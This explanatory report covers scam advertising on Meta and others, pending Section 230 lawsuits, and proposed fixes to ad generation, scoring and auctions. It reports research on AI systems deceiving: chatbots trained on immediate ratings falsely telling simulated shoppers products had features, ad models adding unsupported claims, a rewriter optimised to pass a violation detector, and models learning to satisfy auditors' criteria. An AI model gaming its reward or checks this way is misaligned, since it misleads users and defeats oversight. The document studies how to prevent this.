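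The legal test therefore doesn't depend on how much harm a feature does. Meta could lose its protection if its software wrote one false sentence that few people saw, but keep it if its software showed a scammer's false sentence to a million likely victims. This matters because much of the best evidence of amplification is about how ads are delivered, such as Meta's finding that its system rerouted ads blocked in Taiwan to other countries.

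The Suddeth plaintiffs later dropped their claims about the ads and conceded that the impersonation had happened only in WhatsApp chats, according to *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meta called the concession "fatal". At the August hearing, Seeborg called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

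### What Meta promised its users

The claims in Calise v. Meta don't depend on who wrote the ad. Christopher Calise paid about $49 for a model car engine kit advertised on Facebook and never received it. He and another user sued in 2021, alleging that Meta courted scam advertisers, especially in China, and ignored their violations. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred their claims for negligence, unfair competition and unjust enrichment. The court considered Meta's alleged recruitment and assistance of advertisers neutral because honest advertisers got the same help.

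The court let the contract claims continue because, if Meta promised to remove scam ads, its duty comes from that promise and not from its role as a publisher. Nelson wrote separately that the court should reconsider how broadly it reads Section 230, because a company that profits from unlawful content has an incentive to practice "willful blindness".

The remaining dispute is over whether Meta promised users that it would act against scams. Meta says in its terms that if it learns of harmful content, "we will take appropriate action", and in its community standards that it removes content that defrauds people. In September 2025 Judge Jeffrey White called these "unambiguous and well-defined promises from Meta to users", as Tech Justice Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026) recounts. He also refused to enforce Meta's limit on its liability, finding it unconscionable. In Bouck,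 Seeborg, who sits on the same court, found no such promise. He read the terms as requiring users not to post scams and as expressing only Meta's aspiration to prevent fraud.

White let Meta appeal before trial. Meta argues that the statements about removal warn users that it may take down their posts, and that its disclaimer is reasonable for a free service. In September 2026, Meta told the Ninth Circuit that its terms do not promise the "impossible task of preventing a user from ever being exposed to misleading content", according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

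That is surely right, but the plaintiffs rely on Meta's narrower promise to act once it learns of a scam. It is harder to decide what action is "appropriate". Goldman points out in *Court Fetishizes Facebook’s TOS Statement That It Takes “Appropriate” Content Moderation Actions* that Meta removed the advertiser that cheated Calise, but the advertiser came back under another name. He warns that the plaintiffs' reading could make every self-service ad platform liable for scams that it can't fully prevent.

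If the Calise plaintiffs win, other victims could sue without proving that Meta's AI wrote anything. But Meta could change its terms. Sean Evans, who sued in November 2026, alleges that Meta removed fraud and scams from its list of prohibited conduct in September 2026.

### Complaints filed since December 2025

Courts have not tested the allegations in the newer suits, many of which rely on the leaked Meta documents. The US Virgin Islands' consumer affairs department sued on December 23, 2025, and Tech Justice Law cites its complaint to argue that Meta failed to act on scam ads and facilitated them. The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, sued in Washington, DC, in April 2026. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reports that the federation was contesting Meta's Section 230 defense by July.

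Santa Clara County followed in May with a lawsuit on behalf of the people of California. The county accuses Meta of tracking its revenue from scam ads while assuring users that it was making every effort to stop them, according to *People of the State of California v. Meta*, a case summary by the county's lawyers, Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann.

Rhode Island was the first state to sue over scam ads. It alleges that Meta "helped create, refine, and distribute" fraudulent ads by providing design assistance, targeting and optimization, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office. One example is an ad for a supposed way to reverse Alzheimer's within 45 days. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta's ad library held over 2,000 versions of it. As in Bouck, the number of versions doesn't show whose software made them.

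The state wants penalties, refunds for consumers, Meta's profits from the ads and a court-appointed monitor. Meta previously responded to the leaked documents by saying that it fights scams aggressively because its users don't want them.

The state is suing under its consumer protection law, partly over Meta's own public statements about safety. Section 230 covers information that comes from others, so it probably gives Meta less protection for its own statements. The attorney general's office could therefore win part of its case without showing that Advantage+ generated any ads.

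The private plaintiffs make more detailed claims about the tools. *Meta Crypto Scam Ads Class Action Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026) describes Dassanayake v. Meta, in which three people allege that Advantage+ creative, dynamic creative and the flexible ad format generated and tested variations of crypto scam ads. They also allege that clicking one scam ad made a user more likely to see others. One plaintiff says that she moved more than $225,000 in cryptocurrency to fake platforms and that Facebook then showed her ads for services that claimed to recover lost money.

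Evans alleges that Meta's Advantage+ and Ad Manager created the text and images in scam ads, and that Andromeda, Meta's retrieval system, targeted them at likely victims. *Meta class action alleges company profits from Facebook crypto scam ads* (Richards, 2026) reports that Evans first invested about $50,000 with a fake crypto firm. He then saw ads offering to recover lost money, which used AI-generated videos of lawyers from a real firm that represents Meta. He says the two scams cost him $800,000, his entire savings.

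Both stories are consistent with a feedback loop in delivery, but a recovery scammer could also have targeted such people deliberately. The suits add little independent evidence about how Meta works, and people can introduce errors when they repeat the leaked figures. For example, Richards's summary of the Evans complaint describes the 0.15% revenue limit as barring action against any advertiser above that size. According to Reuters, the limit capped the total revenue Meta could lose from the vetting team's actions.

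### What court records could add

Plaintiffs whose case survives a motion to dismiss can usually demand internal records. For each scam ad, the most useful records would show the advertiser's original text, the variants Meta's tools offered, which variants the advertiser accepted, and the spending, impressions and responses for each version. Researchers could then check whether Meta's versions contained more false claims than the scammer's own, and whether testing moved the budget toward Meta's versions.

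Forrest's case has come closest to producing such records. The court ordered Meta to provide metadata for a sample of about 230,000 scam ads that featured him, according to Startup Daily's *Andrew Forrest featured on 230,000 Facebook scam ads*. If the records were complete, a random sample of 1,000 ads would be enough to estimate the share that Meta's tools had altered, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

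But the records are incomplete. In August 2026 Pitts found that Meta had failed to preserve "final-rendering data", apparently records of how each ad looked when users saw it, even though it could have. Meta's duty to preserve evidence began in 2019, according to Cyber Daily's *Get Zucked! Meta sanctioned over ‘gross negligence’ in Andrew Forrest scam case* (2026). Meta said it took two years to discover that the data existed, which Pitts called "simply not credible". AFP reports that he found gross negligence but no intent to cause harm. As a penalty, the court will tell the jury to treat each missing record as a case in which Meta's tools were used.

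This may be fair to Forrest, but it would make a verdict in his favor weak evidence about the tools. Suppose records survive for 60% of the ads and show that Meta's tools altered half of those. The share of all the ads that the tools altered could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and the jury would have to assume 70%. The ads also go back to 2019, years before Meta offered generative ad tools, so the oldest ones are evidence only about earlier forms of optimization.

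AFP expected a hearing on Meta's immunity by the end of 2026. If Meta loses, it may not be able to appeal immediately. In August the Ninth Circuit dismissed an early appeal over Section 230 in a group of child safety cases against Meta, as the privacy group EPIC explains. More plaintiffs may therefore reach the evidence-gathering stage, but the public may not see the evidence because companies often settle or persuade judges to seal commercial data.

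The Dassanayake plaintiffs propose a separate subclass for people harmed by ads made with Meta's tools. If the court accepts the subclass, someone will have to identify those ads. A monitor like the one Rhode Island wants could identify the current ones before Meta deletes the records.

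## Optimization goals that do not reward deception

Fines and court judgments can make scam ads expensive for a platform, but they don't specify what its software should maximize instead of clicks. A platform could change how it writes ad variants, scores them, sells impressions, or checks the winning ads. Companies already make some of these changes, often to improve ads in general rather than specifically to stop fraud.

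| Step | Remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Check claims against the landing page | In use at Baidu; Microsoft deployed a simpler version by 2021 |
| Generation | Check claims against outside documents; withhold AI variants from suspect advertisers | Proposal |
| Reward | Penalize sellers whose buyers are dissatisfied | In use at Meta |
| Reward | Train on simulated consequences | Tested on chatbots that give advice |
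| Auction | Count the effect of an ad on users' later clicking | In use at Google since 2011 |
| Auction | Penalty bids | In use at Meta |
| Auction | Give up the extra payment or refund it to victims | Proposal |
| Measurement | Have people check a random sample of ads | In use at Baidu |
| Measurement | Audit winning variants and report deception beside CTR | Proposal |

### Checking claims before an ad runs

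AdLlama's training objective had no term for whether an ad was true, though Microsoft had added one to its own system years earlier. *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that writes Bing search ads from landing pages. Its reward combines the predicted click rate, similarity to human-written ads, and a penalty for unsupported phrases such as "free shipping" or "official site".

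The researchers looked for common words that most raised the predicted click rate, then decided by hand which ones to restrict. Under a typical rule, the model loses points if it uses a restricted phrase that appears neither on the landing page nor in the seller's own ad. The table compares versions of the model with and without the penalty.

| What the model read | Penalty | Ads that broke a rule | Predicted click rate |
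|---|---|---|---|
| Landing page | No | 84.0% | 0.357 |
| Landing page | Yes | 0.5% | 0.312 |
| Landing page and search query | No | 89.2% | 0.558 |
| Landing page and search query | Yes | 4.2% | 0.419 |

Without the penalty, almost every ad contained words like "official" and "free". The effect was much larger than the one El and Zou found in their simulated market, and it shows how far a model can go when nothing in its reward discourages false claims. The penalty lowered the predicted click rate by 13% in one setting and 25% in the other. Those rates were another model's predictions, so the actual loss may be smaller.

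A list of phrases covers only a small part of what an ad can claim. Human judges compared 1,000 of the constrained model's ads with their landing pages and found about 5% inaccurate, although only 0.5% had broken a listed rule. In a live test with more than 3.5 million impressions, the constrained model raised clicks by 1.3% and revenue by 1.7% over the baseline.

*Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang, 2023) describes other ways to reduce invention, such as removing unsupported ads from the training data and replacing names with placeholders that the software fills in afterward. It also cites a system in which about 5 to 10% of generated texts contained unsupported information, so the 5% deceptive share assumed in the earlier examples is plausible. Models may partly learn to add such information from people. *Generating Faithful and Salient Text from Multimodal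 Data* (2024) reports that human-written ads for Melbourne houses and Chinese clothing contained a significant amount of information missing from the product data. Some of it may have been true, since an estate agent knows things about a house that aren't in a database, but a model that imitates such ads learns to add details that its data doesn't support.

Baidu now checks whole descriptions instead of listed phrases. *Interactor* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has written descriptions for most of Baidu's search ad traffic since late May 2026. One language model writes a draft. A second compares the draft with the landing page and identifies claims it can't find there, and the first then rewrites the text.

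In one example, a seller of electric pianos offered door-to-door delivery, but the draft ad promised free shipping. The checker flagged this, and the final version offered door-to-door delivery instead. But it still advertised a limited-time discount that doesn't appear in the published landing page text. The seller may have mentioned the discount elsewhere, but a checker should flag claims like this.

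In tests, 87% of the descriptions passed the landing page check, compared with 73% for an earlier Baidu model that had the same rewards but only one attempt. Predicted CTR was almost identical, at 12.4% and 12.3%. By contrast, when Wang and colleagues added a quality reward to RELATE, Baidu's other ad-writing system, predicted conversions fell by 43%. The checker's explanations seem to have mattered a great deal in Interactor, since the share that passed dropped to 71% when the checker gave only a pass or fail.

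The reward weights also make deception unlikely to increase a description's total reward. If the paper lists the weights in the same order as the rewards, a description earns 2 points for passing the landing page check, plus 5 times its predicted CTR. An unsupported claim would therefore have to raise the predicted CTR by 40 percentage points to make up for failing the check.

These results may overstate the system's performance, because the final evaluation used the same instructions as the training check, although a different model applied them. The training checker agreed with human annotators on only a little over 80% of 200 examples. Before ads appear, Baidu also runs a separate filter that deletes 4.3% of the health descriptions each day, while 14% of health descriptions in the test failed the landing page check. Either the check is too strict or the filter lets many unsupported claims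 through. The filter removed all of more than 10,000 texts that people had marked as unsuitable, which makes the first explanation more likely.

Claims can also become false after they are checked, for example when a sale ends. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) describes a system that writes ads for an online store from live product data, which should help keep claims accurate.

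### When the seller's page is false

All these systems compare the ad with what the seller has written, so an ad that repeats a fake shop's false promises will pass.

Software that helps advertisers comply with the rules could even help the fake shop. *R^3* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tencent system that rewrites rejected video ads. It edits the speech and on-screen text, clones the speaker's voice to read the new lines, and rebuilds the video. In training, the system earns its largest reward for satisfying the platform's own violation detector. Smaller rewards encourage it to edit few sentences and preserve the advertiser's meaning, but no reward depends on whether the offer is genuine.

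After rewriting, 76% of the test ads with misleading exaggeration passed the compliance check, as did 99% of those with superlatives. In a live test, advertisers adopted the system's rewrites 21% more often than those of a simpler model. The system helps an honest shop that carelessly called its television the best in the world, but it would also help a fake shop hide its scam by removing the wording that gave it away.

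To catch a false page, the platform needs evidence that the seller doesn't control. It could look up a financial license in a public register, or ask a shop for supplier invoices and delivery records. Fraudsters can forge invoices, and the paperwork would burden small shops, so it makes sense to ask for evidence only when a seller makes a risky claim, such as guaranteed returns or prices far below the market.

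A platform could also withhold AI variants from advertisers that it hasn't verified or that it considers suspicious. Meta already estimates each advertiser's probability of fraud, so it could check that estimate before suggesting any variants. In the Reuters test, Meta's tools offered ten variants to an advertiser whose ad already promised impossible returns.

The direct effect on fraud would probably be modest. If a tool raises clicks by 6.7%, as AdLlama did in Meta's trial, a scammer who loses it gets about 6% fewer clicks and can still write variants with ChatGPT. But the platform would stop adding its own false claims to scam ads, a practice that plaintiffs in several US lawsuits accuse Meta of.

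Withholding AI suggestions would hurt some honest new businesses, because they have no track record and often little marketing experience. A shop that loses the suggestions by mistake can still advertise in its own words, and the platform can restore them once it has verified the owner. Such a mistake does much less damage than a wrongful ban, although withholding suggestions also prevents much less fraud than banning advertisers.

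### Scoring what happens after the click

Even if the platform can't tell which ads are deceptive in advance, it can learn from what happens to buyers. A simple way to use this information is to reduce an ad's score for each complaint:

**Score = CTR × (1 − k × complaint rate)**

Here the complaint rate is the share of clickers who later complain, and k is the weight given to complaints. Suppose a deceptive variant has a click-through rate of 1.5% and a complaint rate of 20%, while an honest one has a click-through rate of 1.0% and a complaint rate of 1%. The honest variant scores higher once k exceeds about 1.7. If people file only a tenth of those complaints, the measured complaint rates fall to 2% and 0.1%, and k must exceed about 17 for the honest variant to score higher.

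A high k makes the score easy to sabotage. When k is 17, an ad's score falls to zero if about 6% of those who click complain. A rival could therefore wipe out the score of an honest ad with 1,000 clicks by filing about 60 false complaints. The platform could reduce this risk by accepting complaints only from people who bought something.

Refunds are harder to fake because somebody has to pay first, but counting completed refunds against a shop would favor a fake shop that never gives them over an honest shop with a generous returns policy. It would be better to count ignored refund requests and payments that banks reverse. Repeat purchases favor honest shops more clearly, although a fraudster could fake them with a few accounts and stolen cards.

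Facebook has used buyers' experiences in this way since at least 2019. Modern Retail (2019) reports that the company surveys people about their purchases and gives an advertiser a score once enough of them have answered. If the score falls below two, the advertiser's ads cost more and reach fewer people. If it falls below one, the page can no longer advertise. According to an undated blog post by Birch, a vendor and so a weaker source, these thresholds still apply, and the survey covers product quality, delivery speed, customer service and whether the product arrived.

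The survey question about whether an order arrived is well suited to catching fake shops, but the answers may come too late. If Facebook needs 20 answers (an invented figure) to score a page and one buyer in ten responds, a fake shop can cheat 200 people before it has a score. Facebook also scores the whole page rather than each ad variant. If an honest shop's software adds a false discount to one variant, that variant can keep winning tests while complaints about it lower the score of the whole page. Linking each survey answer to the variant the buyer saw would fix this second problem.

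To deal with the delay, a platform could limit a new advertiser's spending until its first deliveries are due. The scammer in the earlier auction example needed 15 victims, or about $100 of advertising, to recover the $50 spent on an account, so a $100 limit would remove nearly all the profit. The limit wouldn't stop a scammer who takes $500 from each victim, since 15 victims would bring in $7,500. It would also slow the growth of honest new shops.

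### Learning from consequences

A platform that can't wait for real outcomes could simulate them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this idea on chatbots that advise shoppers. Companies commonly train chatbots on ratings that people give right after a conversation. Such a rating depends on what the user expects to happen, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by lying. The researchers instead simulated what the user would do next and what would come of it, and asked for the rating only afterward:

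**Immediate rating: the value a buyer expects after hearing the advice**

**Hindsight rating: the value of what the buyer gets in the simulation**

Even if the simulation contains errors, the chatbot can't improve its rating by making the outcome sound better than it is, as long as the simulation runs independently of the chatbot's claims.

In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer, played by another language model during training, could not. One simulated customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three had. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while one trained with hindsight said that none did. As training on immediate ratings went on, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while the actual value of their purchases fell below zero.

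Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people and scored each outcome for true utility. A purchase that met the person's requirement scored up to 1, depending on whether a cheaper product would have done as well. Buying nothing scored 0, and an unsuitable purchase scored −1.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the decision, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
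| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The last three differences are much too large to be due to chance. The first row matters most for ad testing, because a company that compared the two chatbots on immediate satisfaction alone would have found almost no difference and might have chosen the one that misled people.

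The participants chose from prepared questions and didn't spend their own money. More importantly, the simulation used the products' true features. An ad platform has only the fake shop's description, and a simulation based on that would predict that the television will arrive. The method therefore looks more promising for stopping an honest shop's software from exaggerating than for stopping fraud, unless the simulation also accounts for the probability that the seller delivers. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated chains of events may need more elaborate simulations.

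Google has studied the real consequences of poor ads, but for its own business rather than for victims. *Focus on the Long-Term* found that people who have seen poor ads click less on ads in general. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) then explained how Google measures this. The company shows one group of users a changed ad system, usually for about three months, and then switches that group and a comparison group to the same system. If one group still clicks less, the earlier ads must have changed its habits.

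In 2011 Google changed its ranking of search ads to account for an ad's long-term effect, giving more weight to users' satisfaction after the click. It also halved the number of ads in its mobile search results over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. In *User Response in Ad Auctions*, Cai, Liaw and Velegkas (2024) develop a theoretical model of such an auction, in which the ads a user sees in one round change that user's click-through rate in the next, and the auction maximizes revenue over all the rounds.

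These effects take weeks to appear, according to internal Google slides (2023) published by the US Department of Justice. Each of the longer studies also yields only one data point, so Hohnhold and colleagues built a model that predicts the long-term effect from immediately available measures of ad quality. *Predicting Bounce Rates* takes a similar approach with the bounce rate, the share of people who leave almost immediately after clicking an ad. It finds that this rate is a good measure of satisfaction and tries to predict it before the ad runs. But a scam victim who stays to enter card details does not count as a bounce, so a convincing fake shop would score well on this measure.

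Lost clicks also understate the harm to victims. Suppose the platform earns $100 a year from a user's ad clicks. The user then loses $200 to a fake shop and clicks half as often for a year. The platform loses $50, so even a perfect measure of its long-term revenue would count only a quarter of the victim's loss.

### Making suspects pay more

Since 2024, suspected fraudsters who fall below Meta's ban threshold have had to pay more to win ad auctions, according to internal documents obtained by Horwitz. The documents call these penalty bids a centerpiece of Meta's work against scams. Meta intended them to cut scammers' profits and the reach of their ads while keeping the cost of enforcement low. It would sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each, offsetting some of the lost revenue.

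Meta's Andy Stone said the goal was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said tests in the months after the launch showed that scam reports fell and overall ad revenue fell slightly. Reuters doesn't give the size of either decline or explain how Meta ran the tests. If Meta randomly chose which suspects to penalize, the fall in reports would be fairly good evidence that the penalties reduced scams, because users' reporting habits should be the same for penalized and unpenalized advertisers.

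Meta hasn't published the size of the penalty either, so suppose it multiplies a suspect's auction score by 0.4. If quality scores are equal, the bid a suspect needs to tie with a rival is:

**Bid per conversion = rival's score ÷ (multiplier × conversion rate)**

If the rival's score is $0.10 per impression and 1.5% of the scammer's impressions lead to a conversion, the penalty raises this bid from $6.67 to $16.67. The next table shows the highest score that each of three kinds of advertiser could afford.

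| Advertiser | Most it can bid per conversion | Conversion rate | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scammer who makes $15 per victim | $15 | 1.5% | $0.225 | $0.09 |
| Scammer who takes $500 per victim | $500 | 1.5% | $7.50 | $3.00 |
| Honest shop, wrongly suspected | $10 | 1.0% | $0.10 | $0.04 |

The penalty drives out the small scammer and also the honest shop, which earns too little per sale to pay more. It has little effect on the large scammer, who would keep winning at this price unless the multiplier fell to about 0.013. Penalty bids therefore favor suspects with high profit margins, who may well be the worst fraudsters.

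The penalty still reduces the number of victims if the large scammer has limited cash. A $1,000 budget buys 10,000 impressions at 10 cents each, which leads to 150 victims, but only 4,000 impressions at the new price of 25 cents, which leads to 60. The scammer wouldn't be short of cash for long, since 60 victims bring in $30,000, so the platform would also have to limit how fast the account can increase its spending.

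A penalty based on the likely harm would be better targeted. Engel and Chickering (2008), in *Incorporating User Utility Into Sponsored-Search Auctions*, argued that search engines should rank ads partly by their value to the user, which may also protect long-term revenue by keeping people searching. For a suspected scam, that value is negative. The platform could subtract the expected loss from the bid:

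**Score = conversion rate × (bid − probability of fraud × loss if it is fraud)**

If the $500 scammer has a 50% probability of fraud, the expected loss is $250 per conversion, and the bid it needs to tie rises to $256.67. An honest shop that sells a $200 television and has a 1% probability of fraud would lose only 2 cents of its 10-cent score. These results depend on accurate probabilities, and the same shop would lose its whole score if the software rated it at 5%. A wrongly suspected shop therefore needs a quick way to show that it is honest under either kind of penalty.

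### Who should keep the extra payment

Penalty bids give the platform a financial interest in letting suspected scammers keep advertising. In the earlier example, removing the scammer cost the platform 4 cents per impression. With the 0.4 multiplier, a scammer who still wins pays 25 cents instead of 10, so removal costs the platform 19 cents. Hua and Spier's model pointed to this problem.

Stone's reply that revenue fell slightly is some evidence that many scammers left, because in this example the platform's revenue would rise unless the penalty cut the scammer's impressions by more than 79%. Revenue could also fall because, when a suspect comes second in an auction, the suspect's lower score reduces what the honest winner pays. Even if total revenue from suspects fell, the platform would still have an incentive to keep the few who pay the higher price.

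If the platform gave up the extra 15 cents, the scammer would still pay 25 cents, but removing the scammer would again cost the platform only 4 cents. The money would do little for victims directly, since at a conversion rate of 1.5%, 15 cents per impression comes to $10 per victim, or 2% of a $500 loss. The main reason to give it up is to change the platform's incentive. If the platform had to give up all 25 cents from advertisers it later confirmed as fraudsters, it would earn more from the honest shop, so it would gain by removing the scammer early.

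The platform could hold the extra payment in a separate account for, say, 90 days. It would return the money to advertisers it cleared and send it to victims in confirmed fraud cases. This would repay honest businesses for the higher price, though not for the sales they lost. Somebody outside the platform should check these decisions, because a platform that loses money on each confirmed fraudster has a reason to confirm fewer of them.

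### Auditing the ads that win

Whatever a platform rewards, it needs to check winning ads for deception. Checking only the winners takes much less work than checking every ad more carefully. In the earlier example with 100 variants, a review that removed 80% of the deceptive ones still left a 65% chance that the winner was deceptive. A person could then examine the winner before the platform spends most of the budget on it, moving on to the next-best variant after each rejection. If that person catches 90% of deceptive ads and the two checks make independent mistakes, the chance that a deceptive variant wins falls to about 10%, and the person examines only about two variants per test.

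An honest advertiser would have to wait for the check, so it makes sense to let the ad keep running on a small budget meanwhile. The advertiser should also be able to appeal, because losing its best variant by mistake would hurt it most.

Random audits show how the whole system is doing. Every month, Baidu samples impressions and has people grade the ads. In June 2026, the share with the top grade was 9 percentage points higher than in the first three weeks of May, before Interactor took over most of the traffic. This is encouraging, although other things may also have changed between the two periods. The top grade measures overall quality, though, and Wei and colleagues don't publish the share of sampled ads that misled people.

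A platform could publish that share beside CTR whenever it tests a new ad-writing model. If Meta had reported that the share of misleading ads rose from 2% to 3% in its AdLlama trial, readers would have judged the gain in clicks very differently. Detecting such a rise reliably would require reviewing about 3,800 ads from each group. At an assumed $5 per review, this would cost $38,000, a trivial amount for a large platform. Buying from a sample of the shops to see whether anything arrives would cost more and take weeks, but it would catch fake shops whose ads and pages look ordinary.

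Fraudsters would try to mislead the auditors too, for instance by showing them a harmless page or swapping the page after the check. Auditors should therefore visit from ordinary home internet connections and return later without warning. If the platform trains its ad-writing model on the auditors' criteria, the model may learn to satisfy them without writing more honest ads, so at least some auditors should use criteria that the people training the model never see.
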